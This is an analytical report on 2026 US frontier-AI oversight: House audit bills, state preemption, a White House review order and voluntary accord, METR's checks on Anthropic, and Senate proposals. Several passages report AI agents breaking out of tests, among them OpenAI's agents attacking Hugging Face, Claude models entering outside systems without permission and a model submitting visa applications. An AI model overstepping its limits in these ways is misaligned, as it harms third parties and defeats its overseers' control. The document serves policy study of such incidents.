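OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the July attack on terms it set. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

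*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final act has no audit requirement either. The audits California dropped would have checked only whether a firm followed its own safety plan, so an auditor could have caught OpenAI's missing risk tiers but would have had no grounds to fail a company for following a weak plan.

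## House bills on disclosure and outside audits

California and New York require frontier AI firms to publish safety plans, but not to let outsiders check them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want a national disclosure rule with mandatory outside audits. In return, states would lose some of their power to regulate AI developers.

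### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, as supporters. Much of the 269-page draft has little to do with frontier AI firms. For example, it would fund AI education and require employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor.

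On 23 July the same six members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described it as the legislative text for one part of the June draft. That part sets rules for frontier developers, and the sponsors changed many of them in the seven weeks between the two texts.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
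| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Check that the firm follows its framework | Licensed auditor, every six months | Any qualified outside auditor, every year |
| Check that the framework is good enough | The same licensed auditor, every six months | Licensed auditor, at least every six months, for the largest developers only |
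| Publication of audit reports | Not required | Redacted report within 30 days |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Limits on state law | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

### Firms, risks and incidents

Both texts apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as California's law does. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by spending as well as revenue over the past three years. A "large" developer has the revenue and spending shown in the table, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. Anthropic's revenue passed $5 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

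A developer counts as large only if it meets both conditions. A lab that had spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would not qualify, so it would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law if better methods let firms build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

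The two definitions of catastrophic risk resemble California's and use the same thresholds for casualties and damage. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers help with making cyber weapons as well as the usual chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The safety frameworks would also cover much the same topics as California's. But the FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days of enactment. The June draft only allowed the Commerce Department to write such rules. In California, a firm can comply by promising little. If the federal rules required every framework to name a measurable limit on risk, a promise merely to "consider" the risk would not be enough. However, an official who disliked regulation could set very low minimums.

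The incident rules go further than California's, which did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face because nobody was hurt. Both House texts count any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even without harm. Neither defines the term, so OpenAI could have argued, as Alan Woodward did, that its agents were doing what it had asked. A breakout from a test into another company's systems would probably still qualify. Members of the public could also file reports, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself without waiting for OpenAI to do so.

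Both texts cap fines at $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. California's law doesn't specify whether each day counts separately. A developer that went 30 days without a required framework could owe up to $30 million. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a fine of $1 million a day would equal slightly more than 1 percent of its revenue.

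### How the audits would work

An audit can check whether a firm keeps its promises or whether those promises are adequate. The June draft assigned both checks to one licensed auditor. The FRONTIER Act separates them into a yearly compliance audit for all large developers and an ongoing assessment for very large ones. California's abandoned audit plan would have checked only whether firms kept their promises.

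The developer would choose and pay the auditor in every case. For a compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act would forbid payment that depends on the result and would bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor would not need a license but would have to show competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety.

Assessors need a license from the under secretary. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that describes its tests, methods, staff qualifications and any subcontractors. The under secretary may grant the license only after finding every part of the plan adequate. The June draft assigned licensing to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

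Both kinds of auditor could see the records, systems and staff they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. A developer could make compliance auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It could set only narrow security rules for licensed auditors, and the auditor's report would have to describe any significant limit on access. A licensed auditor could go beyond the limits that OpenAI set when METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack, and OpenAI would face daily fines if it refused access.

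A licensed auditor would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not keep a bad report from the government. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which would also go to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had signed up. Compliance audits would have the same 30-day deadline, but the company would receive the report first.

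The public might wait two years for the first assessment report, even if the first license came out on the same day as the licensing rules. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, very large developers would have a year after the first suitable license to hire an auditor, and the first report could take another six months. The June draft would have started audits within a year of enactment, but its audit rules would have expired after three years.

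### What follows a bad audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor might find that a developer cannot safely contain its best hacking model during tests and recommend disconnecting the test network from the internet. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The auditor would have seven more days to judge whether that is enough, and the under secretary would have to receive both the response and the auditor's judgment by day 30.

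Nothing in the bill clearly obliges the developer to follow the recommendation. The developer could owe fines for refusing access, hiding the report or misrepresenting its response, but not for having inadequate safeguards. The under secretary is supposed to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but this phrase is in the list of rules for licensing auditors and may not apply to developers. The main pressure would come from publicity and the chance that the under secretary orders another assessment. A compliance audit has more serious consequences, because a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a fine and a court order.

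If the auditor concluded that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the provisional order, and could later challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

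A model with inadequate safeguards might cause a disaster in the next few years without posing an "imminent" risk now. In that case the government would know about the problem from the report but would have little power under the bill to make the company fix it.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any power other than its emergency procedure to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to follow that procedure to repeat June's export controls on Anthropic's models on that ground, but they might avoid it by citing a different danger, such as espionage.

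### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. In a 2013 paper, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem at factories in Gujarat, India. When factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit even though the true level was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports fell sharply, and the factories polluted less.

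Neither House text assigns auditors or pays them from a common fund. Both rely mainly on the threat of losing a license. The June draft required the government to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards, even if the auditor had found the problem and the developer had ignored it. That would have given careful auditors a reason to avoid the riskiest companies. The FRONTIER Act protects an auditor that identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix. It also lets the under secretary order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much as the researchers did in Gujarat, but does not make such checks routine.

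A developer could still replace a strict auditor when the contract ended. Listed companies must disclose a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one, but neither House text has a similar rule. The market could also be very small. If six very large developers shared three licensed auditors equally, each auditor would have two clients and would lose half its assessment business if one left. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on the number of auditors and their independence.

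The vague standard makes it easier to shop for a lenient auditor. Under both texts, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits, and an auditor sees a 1 percent chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. An auditor that put the chance at 15 percent would calculate $150 billion in expected harm and fail it. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well, so a developer could get a model passed by choosing an honest but optimistic auditor.

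Both texts also shield licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, so an auditor would not be liable for carelessness. Without some protection, few organizations could afford the insurance to audit a model that might do billions of dollars of damage. But full immunity for carelessness removes one of the main reasons for auditors to be thorough.

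### The fight over preemption

The House had already tried to limit state AI laws in May 2025, when it passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

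In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft recommendations for Congress.

The White House published that legislative framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law. States would keep general laws against fraud, protections for children, zoning powers over data centers and control over their own use of AI. The framework also advised Congress not to create a new federal AI regulator.

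The two House texts include much of what the White House argued for on preemption, but they also add duties it did not ask for. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies when the June draft came out. The FRONTIER Act would place its new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which might make the bill easier for the administration to accept.

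### What states could still regulate

The June draft would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, frontier or not. Development here means everything before deployment, including training, testing and deciding whether the model is safe to release. A state could not require a safety test before release, but it could regulate how a hospital uses the model afterward. States could also still enforce general laws, and victims could still bring common-law claims such as negligence.

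The freeze on states' own rules and the federal duties on disclosure and audits would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the freeze would not outlast the federal duties.

The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on disclosure of catastrophic risks, audits or incident reports. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit, since California might argue that duties already in force are not new.

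States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. They could probably also protect whistleblowers and make developers pay for harm, because neither subject is on the bill's list. State attorneys general who signed up could sue for the federal fines, but a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would pause their suits.

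### Objections and replies

The June draft drew criticism from labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats within two days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democrats' commission on AI also found it inadequate to the scale of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Some companies also opposed the draft.

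Houchin defended preemption by arguing that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China overtake American companies and do little for consumers. Peters conceded that the draft would not solve everything but called it an encouraging first step. Obernolte and Trahan argued in an op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy will last only if both parties write it.

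The patchwork argument is weak for frontier safety because only three states have laws on it, and they are very similar. A firm that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The argument would be stronger if many more states passed laws with different definitions or conflicting audit rules.

The objection that Congress would replace strong state rules with weak ones only partly applies to the FRONTIER Act. As written, the bill requires more than California or New York does, since it adds audits, minimum standards for frameworks and a broader definition of incidents. But if the under secretary later set low standards or licensed lenient auditors, California could not respond by requiring its own audits. It also could not expand its incident reports, even though OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. A federal minimum that states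 could exceed would avoid this problem, but companies would lose the benefits of a single national rule.

### Where the bills stand

The June draft never became a bill in its full form. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected it to fail in committee or on the House floor. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles such bills, but neither has a leadership role there, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

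The House sent the FRONTIER Act to that committee and to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. On 17 September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that had left committee had reached the House floor. The House then recessed until after the November elections, despite growing calls for action on AI (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026).

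The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December and will lapse when the current Congress ends. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Democratic House, where Trahan and the Democrats who rejected the June draft would be in the majority. Those who rejected the draft could demand stronger duties or a federal minimum that states could exceed. With either change, the bill could lose Republican votes it would need in the Senate, as well as Trump's signature.

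## Voluntary reviews and audits under the White House

While the FRONTIER Act is in committee, the Trump administration has arranged voluntary reviews and audits. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. In September six companies promised to hire outside auditors. No federal law requires companies to do either.

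### Up to 30 days with a model

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Concern about the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to expose flaws in critical software prompted the order, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

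The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets a developer ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of how well the model can hack. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model before the public does, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. In April, Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos by itself. Under the order, officials could have suggested others, such as rural hospitals or local utilities.

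The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would fall outside the review. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials find that a model is dangerous. They could ask the developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to require it.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But officials keep the powers they have under other laws. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A legal commentary on Mondaq argued that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The events of June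 support that view. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the 30-day limit.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review process with developers. The administration kept the resulting framework confidential. On 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organizations wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The White House does not seem to have answered them publicly.

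The organizations accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that early access could give officials the power to keep a model from the public, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. They also warned that a process known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

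The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking test secret. If it published the problems, developers could train models on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the agency. That reason doesn't apply to the review procedure, since disclosing how many models the government has reviewed, how long each review took and whether officials asked for a delay would reveal nothing about the test. Without these facts, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies it is in a dispute with more harshly than others.

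The independence of the government's testers is also in question. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center to report informally to one of its offices. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A tester who answers to the White House may find it harder to report a danger in a model the president wants released, or to clear a model from a company he dislikes.

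### The four layers of the Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text fits on one page, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

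- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
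- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about unintended access responds to incidents at the signatories. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident.

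The board committee might have made a difference at OpenAI. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An executive in a hurry would find it harder to suppress such a warning if the people running the controls could report directly to independent directors. The directors would still have to understand the warning and be willing to delay a product.

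Large listed companies check their accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But financial auditors apply accounting rules that the companies did not write, a public body inspects the auditors' work, and investors can read the auditors' opinion. The accord includes none of these safeguards, so an AI company could set itself an easy standard, hire an auditor who confirms that it meets the standard, and keep the report private.

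The accord also had no deadlines, penalties or means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text states that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed it as a step toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

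### What the signatories had done by December

In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. This incident prompted the task force's first action.

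On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on the first deadlines. The table lists the dates from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the gaps that remain.

| Layer | Date | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | When the controls must be fully working |
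| Internal team | In place by 31 December 2026 | How much authority it has |
| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the first audit must end, and who may read it |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it finds that the company broke the accord |

These dates were all in the future when the companies agreed to them, so by early December the main thing they had done together under the accord was set a timetable. The controls are supposed to watch for problems in "critical areas", but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that nobody has defined these areas. A company that misses a date faces no penalty. The six companies also agreed to communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient for officials but could make it harder for them to notice if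 one company is doing less than the others.

### METR's checks on Anthropic

Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that AI models are complex and "very hard" for outsiders to get into. But the research group METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has checked Anthropic's claims several times in 2026. Anthropic allowed these checks voluntarily, so the results give some idea of what the accord's auditors might achieve.

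In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy and other material, and METR found that the report presented most of its evidence clearly. METR was more critical in May of Anthropic's report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on an internal survey about the use of Anthropic's models, but METR judged that the sample size and question wording made the answers weak evidence about the overall risk. Much of the other evidence was not public. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

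METR went further in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. This time Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate doesn't cover vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, where progress could be slower.

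Faster progress leaves less time to study each model's safety before the next arrives. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Officials who relied on that report would have overestimated how much time they had.

Readers cannot check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern, since rivals could learn from the data which research methods work best. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment on the central question, and that Anthropic decided how much of the evidence to publish.

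Five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not fully adopt METR's view. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the announcement.

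METR's work at least shows that a capable outsider can examine a frontier developer from the inside, find a weakness in its public claims and report it. The accord doesn't guarantee similar scrutiny. Its auditors only have to assess whether a company's controls work, whereas METR's most important finding was about the pace of the research. Access also varies by company, and OpenAI set tight limits on what METR could examine after the Hugging Face attack.

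### The case for voluntary rules

Voluntary rules can take effect faster than legislation. The companies are supposed to have auditors within three months of signing the accord, while the first assessment under the FRONTIER Act could come two years after the bill became law. This comparison slightly overstates the accord's speed advantage, because hiring an auditor is easier than finishing an audit. Congress is also unlikely to act soon. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and Trump opposes new AI legislation.

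Companies can change voluntary rules as they learn. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so if one found a better way to isolate a hacking test in March, the others could adopt it in April. A federal agency would usually have to propose a new regulation and collect comments first. Companies can also promise things that a government would struggle to demand. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, besides delaying its next training run, had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

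A company will show more of its secrets to an evaluator it trusts, as Anthropic did with METR, and its staff may speak more freely without the threat of a fine. This argument for voluntary audits is weakened by the fact that a law can also provide access. The mandatory audits in the House bill, for example, would include unredacted documents. Voluntary evaluators also have a reason to soften their criticism, since the company can decline to invite them again.

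### How easily firms can drop them

AI companies have abandoned voluntary limits before. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed those policies and sought defense partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A promise signed beside the president may be more embarrassing to break than a company policy. Still, AI companies made similar promises to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, and while some could show that they had kept most of them, others could show almost nothing.

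Competition makes it harder for companies to keep their promises. If a 30-day government review delayed a new model and reduced Anthropic's revenue by 2 percent over that period, the company would lose about $54 million, based on its revenue in the first half of 2026. A rival that skipped the review would avoid that loss and might win some of Anthropic's customers. The loss would be smaller if the government tested the model while the company was still running its own tests, but a company that cooperated would still take a larger risk than one that didn't. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the danger.

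Some existing laws make it legally riskier to abandon the accord. Since Anthropic's IPO in November, every signatory except OpenAI has been a listed company or part of one, so investors might sue over a false claim to have an independent auditor. California's SB 53 could matter more, because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a company wrote the accord's voluntary audit into its framework, it would be legally required to carry it out. But a company could leave the audit out, or remove it later by publishing a new framework.

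The government can pressure a company that drops out, as it did with export controls in June. That may keep companies compliant, but it makes the rules depend on what officials want at the time. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer facing an emergency order could demand a hearing and then go to court. But a company that delays a model after a phone call from the Commerce Secretary has no order to challenge, and the public may never learn the reason for the delay.

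## Senate bills on testing and blocking models, and Anthropic's draft

The Trump administration gave no public explanation when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, according to the Cato Institute. In August a group of senators asked what standards the administration applies when it limits access to advanced models. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an unclassified answer within 30 days and urged the administration to work with Congress on lasting public rules.

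By October there were four competing plans for such rules, but only two had legislative text. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had written bills, and Politico had published a confidential draft by Anthropic. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third plan, and the public knew its terms only from press reports. Senator Maria Cantwell issued the fourth in October as a framework, an outline for a law rather than a bill.

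### The talks on a duty of care

Thune is the Republican majority leader, Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar is the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Reuters learned the bill's main terms in September from two Senate aides and others close to the negotiations. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

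A duty of care could fill a gap in the House's FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer ignore an auditor's advice unless a catastrophe is imminent. For example, if an auditor found that a model's filter let through one in twenty questions about making a virus more contagious, and a better filter would cost little, a developer that refused to adopt it could be breaking the law under a duty of care. However, the phrase "with the goal of" might protect a company that tried and failed, and the duty would have little effect unless somebody could enforce it.

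The bill might also cover only a few dangers. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A bill limited to those would not have applied to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face or the summer's other hacking incidents.

The senators disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. In early September, Semafor called the senators' bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and reported that they might introduce it the following week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. Within days, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, predicted difficulties because the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress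 far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identified another obstacle, President Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

The talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on a bill. Any markup, the committee meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it, would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November elections and the new Congress. He had already canceled one markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl, whose sources said the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

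### Warner's bills and Cruz's objection

Warner wanted to make government access to new models compulsory. In July he introduced the first of his two bills, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts the bill with the voluntary reviews in Trump's June executive order.

Warner's July bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The NSA would receive the model's weights and all the software needed to run it, so officials could test the model on their own computers without the developer watching. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could also test the model's effects on their systems before its public release. However, the NSA would then hold copies of the country's most valuable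 AI models, which would make it an attractive target for foreign spies.

The July bill defines a frontier model by what it can do rather than by the computing power used to build it. A model counts if it performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This is broader than the executive order's test, which covers only hacking. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop tests to decide which abilities qualify. Until the board finished them, a developer could honestly misjudge whether the law applied to its model.

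A developer that released a frontier model without giving the NSA access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, with no maximum. The minimum is about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the first half of 2026. The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A developer could withdraw a model that customers use over the internet, but not an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

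The NSA could advise a developer after testing, but this guidance would be "voluntary" under the bill. A developer that had provided access on time could release the model regardless of the test results.

In September Warner sought a vote on another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would give the government 45 days with a model, more than twice as long as the July bill and 50% longer than the executive order. It would also set two reporting deadlines, 30 days and 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline matches the one for incident reports in New York's law and the FRONTIER Act.

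Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, the day six AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House. Cruz objected, which blocked it. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the Internal Revenue Service, passed the Senate and went to the House. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner would not give up on the AI bill.

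Apart from the merits of a 45-day review, Cruz had reason to object because the bill would have bypassed the committee he chairs and moved ahead of the bill he was negotiating. The Senate also rarely imposes such a large duty on an industry without a recorded vote. But his own talks had stalled, so the Senate had no bipartisan text to consider.

### Cantwell's case for government testers

Cantwell is the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee. In March she said she was "committed" to a federal standard that would assure the public that AI is safe and will not endanger national security, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). At a later hearing, she said the federal government must lead the testing of frontier models and involve the National Laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell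 Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Her October framework followed from a dispute over the government's role, which she and some safety groups wanted to be larger than Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were considering.

Her argument is strongest for weapons. Several National Laboratories work on nuclear weapons or biodefense, and their staff know which technical details would bring an attacker closer to a working weapon. Much of that knowledge is classified, so a private evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. But the government might struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, because AI companies pay far more. Government testers can also come under political pressure, as the White House's dealings with the Commerce Department's testing center suggest.

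### What Anthropic drafted

Anthropic gave its draft to a few congressional offices. After Politico published the text on 16 October, the company confirmed it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson described it as a version of the policy framework Anthropic had promoted since June. Quartz (2026) reported that the June framework called for mandatory independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. It would cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

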